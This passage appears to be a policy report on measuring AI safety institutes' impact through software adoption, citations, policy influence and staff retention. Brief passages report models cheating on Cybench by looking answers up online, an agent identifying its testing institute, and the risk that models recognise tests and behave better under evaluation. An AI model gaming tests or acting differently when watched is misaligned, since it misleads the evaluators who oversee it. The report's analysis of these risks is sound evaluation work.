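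Most of these downloads come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that PyPI does not display download counts on its own pages, partly because they are "highly inaccurate". Some errors make the count too low. For example, a computer that keeps a copy of a package can reinstall it without downloading it again.

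Other organisations run mirrors, which are copies of the whole store. Mirrors raise download counts by copying every new release, whether or not anyone wants it, but the counts miss people who install packages from a mirror. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* explain that the site leaves known mirrors out of its main figures but cannot easily separate out downloads by automated build systems.

Download counts can be much higher than the number of people using a tool. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, had about 100 million downloads a month but 1.2 million website visitors, according to *PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk by Estève, one of its developers. On one day in May 2025, over half the downloads came from machines running Amazon's versions of Linux, which suggests they were cloud systems. Only 10–15% of downloads were labelled as automated builds, so filtering those out would probably leave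 most automated downloads in the count.

Estève considers download figures acceptable for a rough idea of adoption, but misleading as proof that a particular decision made a package more popular, which is the kind of proof a treasury official assessing AISI would want.

### Named users and dependent work

Evidence from named users is stronger, especially if they gave something up to switch to Inspect. Apollo Research, one of the private evaluators that now work inside OpenAI, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, after which the organisation decided to build all its new evaluations in Inspect. It expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks moving its old tests across, but it accepted this because Inspect would provide features that would have taken it months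 to build.

METR made a similar choice. On the website for *Vivaria*, its earlier testing tool, METR advises new projects to consider Inspect instead. It has also built *Hawk*, a platform for running Inspect evaluations on many cloud machines at once. Software like this is dependent work, meaning its makers would have to rebuild or abandon it if Inspect disappeared.

The American institute, CAISI, also uses Inspect. NIST describes it as the framework that CAISI uses to run evaluations, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 used Inspect's built-in agent. AISI reported in June 2026 that other government institutions had adopted Inspect, but did not name them. AISI also says that companies use it.

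More than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by then. Contributing takes more effort than downloading and leaves a public record, so an auditor could count how many contributors work outside AISI and how many came back after their first change. The total alone counts someone who corrected a spelling mistake the same as someone who wrote a major feature. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* recorded 1,281 stars for the project around August 2025, but a star is only a bookmark that takes one click to add.

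The most useful figure would be the number of organisations that published an evaluation using Inspect in a given year. Suppose 60 such evaluations were published, 35 by AISI or researchers it funds and 25 by ten other organisations. AISI should then report the ten independent users as well as the 60 evaluations.

### Citation counts for research

A paper's citation count is the number of later publications that refer to it. Researchers in some fields cite much more than in others, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Field-weighted citation impact adjusts for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1 is average. An institution's score is the mean of its papers' scores, as in this invented example:

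| Paper | Citations | Average for similar papers | Field-weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology experiment | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Computer security study | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Statistical method | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Preprint on jailbreaks | 90 | Not indexed | None |

The institute's score is 1.67 ((3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3), or 67% above average. The score excludes the institute's most cited paper because the databases that calculate these scores generally leave out preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. This is a serious gap for AI safety, where researchers rely heavily on preprints and some never submit them to a journal.

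Citations also take time to accumulate, because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and publish it. Scores are unstable in the meantime. If similar papers average 0.5 citations after a few months, a paper's second citation raises its score from 2 to 4. The score may take several years to settle, and by then companies will have replaced the models the paper studied.

Citations of joint papers are hard to attribute to a single institute. In October 2025, AISI published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. If the study had 90 citations, each of the three organisations could claim all 90, and a reader who added up their claims would get 270. Giving each organisation 30 would fix the total but assume equal contributions. Neither method shows whether Anthropic would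 have done the study without AISI.

Grants make it even harder to decide which papers to count as AISI's. In February 2026, the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs with partners, announced its first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million. AISI could reasonably list the resulting papers, but it should keep them separate from papers by its own staff.

### What AISI and CAISI published in 2025 and 2026

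AISI's blog lists 33 posts from 2025 and 41 from January to late October 2026. The rise suggests that AISI was communicating more, but these are not counts of research papers. At least seven of the 2026 posts announce partnerships, funding or meetings, and others introduce software or report tests of a single model.

AISI's most prominent paper is a study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. According to Beaumont, it was the institute's first paper in that journal and had more than 76,000 participants. Publication in *Science* is good evidence of quality, because the journal is highly selective and uses outside reviewers, but it is not evidence that any company or government did something differently. A year after publication, it is also too early to learn much from the paper's citations.

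CAISI's public output is harder to assess by counting citations. NIST's list of CAISI news includes evaluations of DeepSeek's models and posts on the science of measuring AI. Citation databases rarely index government web pages like these, so CAISI could have a citation count close to zero even if every other institute had read its work.

### How NIST valued its encryption standard

Counts of users and citations do not measure the value of adoption. NIST has tried to measure this value for scores of its own programmes by estimating the costs that industry avoided. Its largest estimate is for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. NIST chose the method through an open international competition and published the standard in 2001 to replace an older one that had become vulnerable to attack.

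In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, a study commissioned by NIST, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) examined what it would have cost industry to develop and adopt a strong replacement for the previous encryption standard without NIST. From interviews with experts, they identified seven kinds of avoided cost, including slower processing, incompatible systems, data breaches and lost sales. In their counterfactual, competing methods divided the market until about 2005, after which industry settled on something like Camellia, a Japanese method similar to AES.

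In early 2018, researchers surveyed suppliers and users of encryption. A firm might report the year it adopted AES, its 2017 encryption budget, and how many times larger that budget would have to be if encryption were slower. The researchers used such answers to estimate the firm's savings for each year. Of the 169 respondents, 74 gave enough figures for a direct estimate.

Leech and colleagues then extrapolated from the 74 respondents to the other 95, predicting their savings based on industry and type of organisation. They scaled the results up to seven sectors of the US economy by number of employees.

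| Group | Benefits, at their value in 2017 | Benefit per dollar NIST spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 respondents with usable figures | $3.6 billion | $29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | $70 |
| Seven sectors of the economy | $250.6 billion | $1,976 |

(The study gives the first amount as $875 million at its value in 1996. The table converts it to 2017 with the study's own interest rate of 7% a year.)

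NIST's press release presented the $250 billion as a minimum. In *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit*, the security expert Schneier (2018) wrote that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study's quality.

The largest figure is the least reliable because $124.4 billion of it comes from health care, which had only 13 respondents, whose organisations employed less than 0.5% of the sector's workers. If those organisations had saved twice as much per employee as the rest of the sector, the national total would be about $62 billion too high. They may well have been unusual, since many respondents were recruited through professional associations, and people who knew and cared about encryption were probably more likely to reply.

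The counterfactual is uncertain too. When the survey asked what would have happened without AES, 49% of responses were that the market would have split among industry subgroups, but 19% were that industry would have united around another strong method. If industry had united, it would have avoided many of the costs of incompatible systems even without AES. The ratios also leave out spending on AES by others, such as the National Security Agency, although Leech and colleagues doubted that including it would change the overall result.

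They called their estimates conservative because they assumed that firms would have had to deal with only one extra encryption method, and because many respondents reported benefits they could not quantify. The figure of $29 per dollar is therefore fairly credible as a rough estimate, though it depends on people's guesses about what would have happened without AES. The median across 23 other NIST projects was $11.

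### Whether the method would work for Inspect

A similar study of Inspect could ask users how much they saved by not building their own framework. It could also include the cost of duplicated work and of converting tests between frameworks, which Apollo Research had found "quite painful" in earlier collaborations. When AISI launched Inspect Evals in 2024, it complained that organisations were each writing their own versions of the same tests.

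Suppose 50 organisations each saved six months of an engineer's time, at £10,000 a month, but spent one month switching to Inspect. The net saving would be £2.5 million. If 60% of them would have found an equally good free tool anyway, the saving attributable to Inspect would be £1 million.

That adjustment matters because alternatives exist. METR had already released Vivaria, which could have spread further if Inspect had not appeared. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* lists some features Vivaria had that Inspect lacked, such as letting people rate an agent's possible next actions. More recently, Quesma chose a rival framework, Harbor, for its coding benchmark, as *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes.

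AISI could ask new users now what they would have used instead, while they still remember, rather than wait two decades for such a study. Apollo Research wrote its account when it made the switch, so the account is better evidence on this question than a recollection from 2040 would be.

But the result would mostly measure savings for testers rather than safety for the public. The AES study could estimate the value of avoided breaches because researchers had already published an average cost for a data breach. There is no comparable average for the cost of a dangerous ability that testers would have missed without Inspect.

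### Whether a popular tool spreads mistakes

If most institutes use the same software, they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose three institutes test a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³) if their errors are independent, but 20% if they use identical tests and settings and always fail together. A count of the software's users would rise along with this risk.

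The risk that institutes will make the same errors depends on what they share. Two institutes can both use Inspect but run completely different tests. Sharing a default agent is more worrying, because if the agent handles some kinds of task badly, every institute that relies on it will underestimate models on those tasks. NIST reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 with Inspect's standard agent and limits of 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, depending on the benchmark.

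Institutes that share a test can also share its faults. CAISI found that models had solved some tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, by looking up the answers online. NIST lists three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. Any institute that gave models internet access for the same challenges could have recorded inflated scores.

A common tool might also make tests easier for models to recognise. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. If models learned to recognise Inspect tests, they could behave better in every institute's tests than they do with the public.

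There are good replies to the objection. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that open code lets independent researchers review Inspect, which they cannot do with a company's private framework. Shared software can also help find mistakes. CAISI discovered the cheating with an automated transcript review system it had built using Inspect. Without common tools, each institute would probably have made more errors of its own, and other institutes would have found them harder to spot.

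The benefits probably outweigh the risk as long as institutes keep writing some of their own tests and agents. AISI could measure this by asking users which parts of Inspect they have replaced. It could also rerun a few important tests each year in another framework, such as Harbor, with someone else's agent, and publish how often the results differ.

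## Tracing citations in policy documents

Software like Inspect mostly reaches people who test AI models. To influence laws and budgets, an institute has to reach ministers and officials. A common sign that it has done so is a policy citation, which is a reference to its work in a document written for or by policymakers. Counting these citations takes little effort, but the total depends heavily on which documents a database collects, and most citations give little evidence of why anyone made a decision.

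### How the databases find a citation

Two commercial databases, Altmetric and Overton, collect policy citations on a large scale. Altmetric also tracks other mentions of research, such as those in news stories and social media posts, while Overton specialises in policy. Overton gathers documents from governments, think tanks, non-governmental organisations and intergovernmental bodies, and adds new ones every week (*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, 2022).

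Both databases work in roughly the same way. Software visits a list of websites, downloads new documents and converts them to text. It then looks for anything that resembles a reference and compares the authors, title and year with records of published research. If it finds a match, it links the document to the publication's DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers give to journal articles and many other works. An institute's total is the number of links to its publications.

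Each step can introduce errors. A scanned document may produce garbled text, and a shortened title may match the wrong paper or none. Overton also counts a reference as scholarly only if the cited work has a DOI, which blog posts like AISI's normally lack. Overton links policy documents to each other, so it could still record a reference to a government report, but an evaluator who looked only at scholarly references would miss it.

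Informal mentions are harder to find. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks by experts from many countries. He named the report and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, in the middle of a sentence, so software that looks for formatted references could easily miss the mention. If the software did find it, someone would still have to decide whether AISI, which provided the report's secretariat, deserved any of the credit.

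### What the databases leave out

According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), Overton contains 17.5 million documents from 193 countries or regions, which cite 6.9 million different publications with DOIs.

The choice of database can still greatly change the result. Using Altmetric, Haunschild and Bornmann found in 2017 that policy documents had mentioned fewer than 0.5% of the papers they checked. The later climate study found a share of nearly 5% using Overton. The two figures cover different papers and years, so they aren't directly comparable, but Overton's larger collection probably explains much of the tenfold gap. Szomszor and Adie (2022) also concluded in *Overton* that the Overton database tracks substantially more policy citations than Altmetric, though Adie founded Overton and so has an interest in the result. An institute that switched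 from Altmetric to Overton could therefore report a large rise in influence without any change in what policymakers read.

Filtering the results by research database also affects the count. Of the publications that Overton's documents cite, 95% appear in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, but only 70% appear in Web of Science, a more selective one. An evaluator who counted only papers in Web of Science would miss the other 30%, and could miss a larger share of the cited AI safety research, because much of that field's work appears as preprints.

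About 67% of Overton's documents are in English, and Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented. Suppose the database captures 80% of British policy documents but only 20% of Japanese ones. If 100 documents in each country cited that country's institute, the British institute would appear to have four times as much influence as the Japanese one.

Overton had about as many documents from Peru and Uruguay as from Brazil and Chile, which Szomszor and Adie took as a hint of fairer coverage. But Brazil has around 60 times as many people as Uruguay, and its governments presumably publish far more. The similar totals could mean that Overton is missing most of Brazil's documents.

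The type of document also biases citation counts. Overton defines policy documents "very broadly", so a think tank's pamphlet can count as much as a ministry's decision to change the law. Cabinet papers, private briefings and classified advice add nothing to the count because they aren't public.

An institute could estimate how much a database misses by checking it against uses the institute already knows about. If staff can name 40 public documents that relied on the institute's work and the database finds 24 of them, it has found 60% of the known uses. Its share of all uses is probably lower, because staff are more likely to know about prominent documents, which the database is also more likely to include.

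### From 200 mentions to eight

Even correctly matched citations need sorting. Suppose a database finds 200 mentions of an institute in a year, and an evaluator reads them all:

| Step | Removed | Remaining | Share of the original total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All mentions | | 200 | 100% |
| Remove duplicates, such as copies of a document on two websites | 60 | 140 | 70% |
| Remove documents from the institute's own government | 90 | 50 | 25% |
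| Keep only those in which a finding supports a stated decision | 42 | 8 | 4% |

The 42 documents removed at the last step might list the institute among bodies working on AI, or cite its research as background. Neither use is dishonest, but the institute would give a very different impression by publicising the figure of 200 rather than eight.

Excluding documents from the institute's own government is the most debatable step. It prevents officials from raising the count by citing their colleagues, but advising that government is one of the institute's main jobs, so the 90 excluded documents may include the most important uses of its work. If six of them also contained a finding that supported a decision, the total would be 14 instead of 8. Publishing the domestic and foreign figures separately would be better.

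The last step also depends on the reader's judgement. If two people each picked eight documents but agreed on only five, the result could be from five to 11. Reading the 140 distinct documents at half an hour each would take one person 70 hours, or about two weeks, so an institute could reasonably have two people each read them all.

Emran Mian's list of AISI's achievements and NIST's performance measure for CAISI both leave out policy citations.

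Even a clear case of influence can be credited to the wrong body. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), an article on how the institutes inform governance, reports that Japan modeled its guidelines on NIST's framework for managing AI risks. That is stronger evidence than a footnote, because Japan's guidelines changed. But NIST published the framework in January 2023, ten months before the American institute existed. An evaluator counting citations of NIST's work on AI would have to exclude the framework from the institute's total.

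### Why policymakers cite research

Research cited in support of a decision may not have influenced it. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), by the policy scholar Carol Weiss, describes seven meanings of the "use" of research, which evaluators now usually group into three. Instrumental use means that a finding directly shapes a particular decision. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem, perhaps over several years, without determining any one decision. Symbolic use means that officials cite research to defend a decision they have already made, or to postpone one.

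Suppose a ministry announces that AI companies must report failures of their safeguards, and a footnote cites an institute's finding that its testers got past every safeguard they tried. Officials may have planned to leave reporting to the companies and changed their minds when they read the finding, which would be instrumental use. They may instead have learned from two years of briefings that safeguards are fragile, and added the footnote as an example. Or the minister may have promised the rule in a speech and then asked someone to find evidence for it. The footnote would be the same in each case, so an evaluator would have to interview the officials or read their drafts to know which happened.

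Weiss thought research might most often reach policy through the slow, conceptual route. She observed that policymakers could rarely name a study that had influenced them, even when research had shaped their general outlook. Since they cannot cite a study they cannot name, citation counts are likely to miss much of the influence of a body like AISI, whose stated purpose is to inform governments.

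Citations in parliamentary debate are ambiguous in the same way. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer quoted AISI's warning about a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. The minister replied that the government took the institute's advice very seriously. The warning may have changed how ministers thought about the risk, but the reply could equally have been a polite way to avoid promising anything.

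### The letters of November 2026

AISI's letter to Andy Burnham had a far more visible effect. The directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated it Sunday 29 November 2026. The next afternoon, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other Commons committees. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him reading one passage about AI companies using AI to build their next models and another warning that capabilities could outpace human control. That evening, the government published Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

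These events would be hard to trace with citation software, because government letters rarely have DOIs and spoken evidence has no footnotes. The government's website lists the prime minister and his office as the source of AISI's letter, so software that relied on that listing would attribute the advice to Burnham, who received it, rather than to AISI. AISI also posted the letter on its own site, which could create a duplicate record. Software might more easily find a reference to AISI in Burnham's evening letter, but that would add little evidence, because he had already quoted AISI in public that afternoon.

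Burnham's own words are unusually strong evidence of influence. He told the committee that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute" (AISI) and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He also set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI had briefed him by letter on the growing risks. It also announces a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

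The dates make it doubtful that the letter itself prompted all this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter arrived. His office published its announcement at 15:14 on the Monday, ten minutes before it published the letter. Officials could hardly have prepared four principles, a cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 in a single day.

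Others can claim some of the credit. Liam Byrne, the MP whose question prompted Burnham's statement, said the principles echoed many in a report his committee had published two weeks earlier. Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to allow.

The letter probably served mainly to support decisions that Burnham had already largely made, which would be symbolic use. But AISI had been talking to him in the preceding days, and those conversations may have helped shape the decisions. If so, someone tracing a citation of the letter would correctly credit AISI but would attribute its influence to the letter instead of the conversations.

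According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI's letter also included estimates of how quickly the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete is doubling, but neither passage Burnham read out contained them. The statistic he cited came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An evaluator applying the last step of the earlier table would have to decide whether the directors' judgement about the future, which they called "highly uncertain", counts as a finding.

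### Impact case studies

British universities document influence that citations miss through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that helps determine their public research funding. They submit case studies a few pages long. Each one summarises the research, describes what changed outside academia because of it, and lists sources that can corroborate the claim, such as official documents or statements from people who used the research. Panels of academics and outside users grade the case studies on how many people the change reached and how much it mattered to them. The REF calls any such change "impact", although many of these changes would count only as outcomes in the hospital example.

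A case study of Burnham's announcement could include AISI's earlier briefings and testimony from his advisers, as well as the letter. It could also explain what the other contributors did.

Tracing citations takes much more work than counting them. In *Preparing impact submissions for REF 2014*, RAND Europe estimated that universities spent £55 million on the impact part of that year's assessment. The median case study took about 30 days of work and cost £7,500. Those costs are a burden across thousands of case studies, but an AI safety institute would need only a few. Five a year would cost £37,500 at those prices, less than 0.1% of the average £60 million a year AISI receives under its current four-year settlement.

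Reliability is a bigger problem than cost. In 2014, the panels gave the top grade to 44% of the impact they assessed and the second-highest to another 40%. Universities choose which cases to submit, so these grades reflect their best examples and cannot be used to estimate how often research has an effect. An institute's results would have the same bias if it selected its own cases.

Good writing may also help a case study score well. *Writing impact case studies* (Reichard et al., 2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring submissions from 2014. It found that 84% of the high-scoring ones described benefits to specific groups and gave evidence of their reach and significance, compared with 32% of the low-scoring ones. This was part of what the panels were supposed to reward. But the high-scoring texts were also easier to read, and the researchers suggested that style may have contributed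 to the grades.

Szomszor and Adie checked whether policy citations agreed with the panels' 2014 grades and found a correlation in some subjects but not others. In subjects where the two correlate, counting citations takes little effort and might help an evaluator choose which cases to investigate. Assuming that the same relationship holds for AI safety institutes would be risky because they do much of their work through private advice.

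To reduce the selection bias, an auditor, rather than the institute, could choose the cases, either at random or by starting with a government decision and working backwards through the evidence officials used. Working backwards can reveal influence that nobody cited. For Burnham's four principles, the auditor could ask for drafts dated before 29 November, compare them with AISI's earlier advice and Byrne's report, and interview the officials who wrote the drafts.

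## Measuring the expertise that institutes keep

Ministers can use advice about AI well only if someone in government can tell whether it is right. Without such people, a government has to ask AI companies what their own test results mean. This is the main reason to treat an institute's staff as an indicator of its impact.

When it argued for a larger budget for CAISI, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said the government has too few experts to brief policymakers well. As a result, briefings are infrequent and often "high-level and sanitized". Competing companies also keep much of what they know about frontier models secret. The think tank said neglected questions include whether AI systems already running on classified government networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

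Answering questions like that takes more than a test score. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the test question was faulty.

### Six measures of staff

Consider an invented institute that starts the year with 100 staff, loses 25 and hires 30.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
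| --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount | Everyone employed on a given date | 105, up from 100 |
| Technical headcount | Staff who can design, run or interpret tests | 66, down from 70 |
| Seniority | Staff experienced enough to lead a test | 8, down from 12 |
| Vacancy rate | Share of funded posts that are empty | 15 of 120, or 12.5% |
| Retention | Share of the original staff still there a year later | 75% |
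| Destinations of leavers | Where the 25 went | 10 to AI companies, 6 elsewhere in government, 9 to other jobs |

The institute could truthfully announce 5% growth, even though it has fewer people who can test a model and has lost a third of those who can lead a test.

If a quarter of the staff leave every year, about 42 of the original 100 will remain after three years (0.75³), and people will stay for about four years on average (1 ÷ 0.25). Headcount will still rise to about 112 over those three years if the institute keeps hiring 30 people a year. These figures assume that new and longer-serving staff are equally likely to leave. If most of the leavers are recent hires, more of the original staff will remain.

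### What AISI discloses

DSIT and the AI Security Institute's *About* page both put AISI's technical staff at over 100, which would still be true if the number fell from 140 to 101.

The best public evidence on individual posts comes from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service. Departments normally have to hire through fair and open competition, but the Commission can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI came to the Commission in 2024 because the specialists it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

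The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let AISI make several appointments under agreed conditions without seeking permission for each person. The conditions covered the type of role and the selection method, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on its appointments. The Commission then expanded the pilot and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

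This supports Cavanaugh and Camilleri's view that AISI can attract talent, but it doesn't show whether AISI keeps the people it hires. Some people's contracts also limit how long they stay. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior or highly paid AISI appointees, including the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments.

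If those appointments began around the dates on the list, they will all end between April and October 2027. AISI can ask to extend them, but the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page says that extensions at this level need the Commission's prior approval. AISI's retention figure for 2027 will therefore depend partly on which contracts officials extend. If everyone at an institute had a two-year contract and none were extended, half the staff would leave each year however much they liked the job.

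Short appointments also make it harder for staff to get security clearance. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A specialist who moves to London for a 24-month appointment may qualify only as it ends. An institute that uses classified information to test models should therefore count its cleared technical staff separately.

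Vacancies are harder to judge from outside. The same page lists no open technical roles, which could mean that every post is full, that AISI has paused hiring or that it is recruiting by other means. One AISI advert invites researchers to register their interest in case a role arises. To calculate the vacancy rate, outsiders would need a published number of funded posts.

### Pay

The AI Security Institute's job advert, *Expression of Interest*, lists five levels of technical pay, from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and the other £70,395 is a "technical allowance" for specialists. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only, which adds about £21,600 at this level.

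By comparison, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for running the institute. A top researcher could therefore earn more than a director at the lower end of that range.

AI companies generally pay more, often partly in shares whose value is uncertain. An AISI researcher on £145,000 who turned down a job at twice the salary would give up £290,000 over a two-year appointment. The gap may have widened. An earlier advert, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, had the same total pay bands but a smaller base salary. At Level 4, the base has since risen from £42,495 to £47,355, while the total has stayed at £85,000 to £95,000. At the current contribution rate, this change adds about £1,400 a year in pension contributions but does not raise pay before tax.

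People also join institutes for reasons other than pay. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. One reason he gave for joining was that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. AISI also advertises early access to frontier models as a benefit of the job, so an interruption in access like the one in September 2026 could make both recruitment and testing harder.

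AISI could find out how much pay matters by asking everyone who declines an offer or resigns what they expect to earn instead. Raising the allowance might help if most leavers are doubling their salaries, but if they are moving to universities for less money, pay is probably not the cause.

### AISI's leaders and where they went

AISI has had three directors in three years. The first, Oliver Ilott, became the government's interim director general for AI in August 2025, and his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AISI among his responsibilities. His successor, Adam Beaumont, joined as interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Henry de Zoete then took over.

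A retention rate would count both departures as losses, even though Ilott had moved to a job overseeing the institute and GCHQ had gained someone who had run it. De Zoete had already led the work that included setting up AISI when he was the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to his biography, *Henry De Zoete*.

Press reports can also make existing staff look like new hires. UKTN's article described Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, as joining AISI from elsewhere in government. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI and had since held several leadership posts at the institute, most recently helping to run its research unit. A count of arrivals based on news stories would have wrongly included one of AISI's longest-serving leaders.

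The technical leadership has changed more. Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would remain as vice-chair while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford. AISI's careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. A chief scientist may be harder to replace than a director, because experienced officials are far more common than people who have led research teams at frontier companies and want to work for a government.

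### Departures at NIST and CAISI

CAISI does not seem to publish a headcount. The Institute for Progress calculated that CAISI had roughly $15 million in 2026 and estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, based on a salary of $195,200. That budget would pay for about 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computing or contractors. CAISI could have more staff than that if many are junior, but AISI is clearly much larger.

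Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February that probationary employees at NIST, the US AI Safety Institute's parent organisation, expected to lose their jobs imminently, and that the institute would be "gutted". Probationary employees are usually recent hires, so a new institute is especially exposed to such cuts. The report describes what staff expected, not how many people left.

Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said in 2026 that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in 2025, according to CyberScoop. His laboratory had 289 staff after losing about 89 over the previous year. If it hired no one in that time, it lost 24% of its staff, almost the same rate as in the invented example, which also included 30 replacements.

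CAISI's leadership has been less stable than AISI's. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, was named the first director in February 2024 (ANSI, 2024). In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the department had ousted Burns after four days.

The reason is disputed. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. If the second account is right, CAISI's records might not show a departure.

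The replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He had much more experience than Burns in running large scientific programmes, but Burns had worked inside frontier AI companies. A measure of seniority would have to specify which kind of experience it counts. Fall resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirmed with the Commerce Department, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head.

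More departures may follow. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The government would keep their knowledge, but CAISI, which has perhaps 40 staff, would lose three of its most senior people if they stopped working on tests.

### What turnover does to performance

The damage from unstable leadership, which Khanna's letter presents as a failure in itself, depends on how much the work suffers. No study has measured this effect at an AI safety institute, so the evidence has to come from other public services.

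*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Because the elections were so close, the two groups of towns should have been similar in other ways. A change of party led to many more municipal staff being replaced, including in schools. Test scores in the municipal schools were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores showed no such fall in schools in the same towns that were outside the mayor's control.

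The effect is small, and teaching differs from testing AI models. New mayors may also have changed schools in ways other than replacing staff. But the study is relevant to CAISI because politics caused the turnover, as it apparently did in Burns's case.

Research on American procurement is closer to technical work. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues, 2020) used staff surveys to measure the competence of federal offices and compared it with their contract outcomes. Because competent offices might get easier contracts, the study used the deaths of certain employees as a source of change in competence unrelated to the contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the benefit, which suggests that breaking up a good team does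 more harm than losing the same number of people from different teams.

An institute could estimate part of the loss itself. If each of the 30 new hires in the example worked at half speed for six months, the institute would lose 7.5 person-years of work (30 × 0.5 × 0.5). It could also compare how long teams with many newcomers and teams with few take to find a fault planted in a test model.

Some turnover is useful, though, because AI changes quickly. A tester who left a frontier company last month may know about training methods that a colleague with four years at the institute has never used. A retention rate of 100% would therefore be a poor target.

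### Staff who leave for AI companies

The ten leavers in the example who joined AI companies could be a concern for two reasons. They took knowledge of the institute's tests, and of the tests' weaknesses, to the companies it examines. Testers who hope to work for a company may also test its models less strictly while they are still in government.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. The patents they granted tended to be lower quality, judging by later citations.

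But a tester who moves to a company may also teach its staff to find faults earlier, and former colleagues in government will know whom to call there about urgent findings. Hoping for such a job could even make testers tougher, because finding a serious fault is a good way to impress an employer. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the American financial regulator, many of whom later joined private law firms. Its results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers pursue cases more aggressively to show their skill, though it could not rule out that some did favours.

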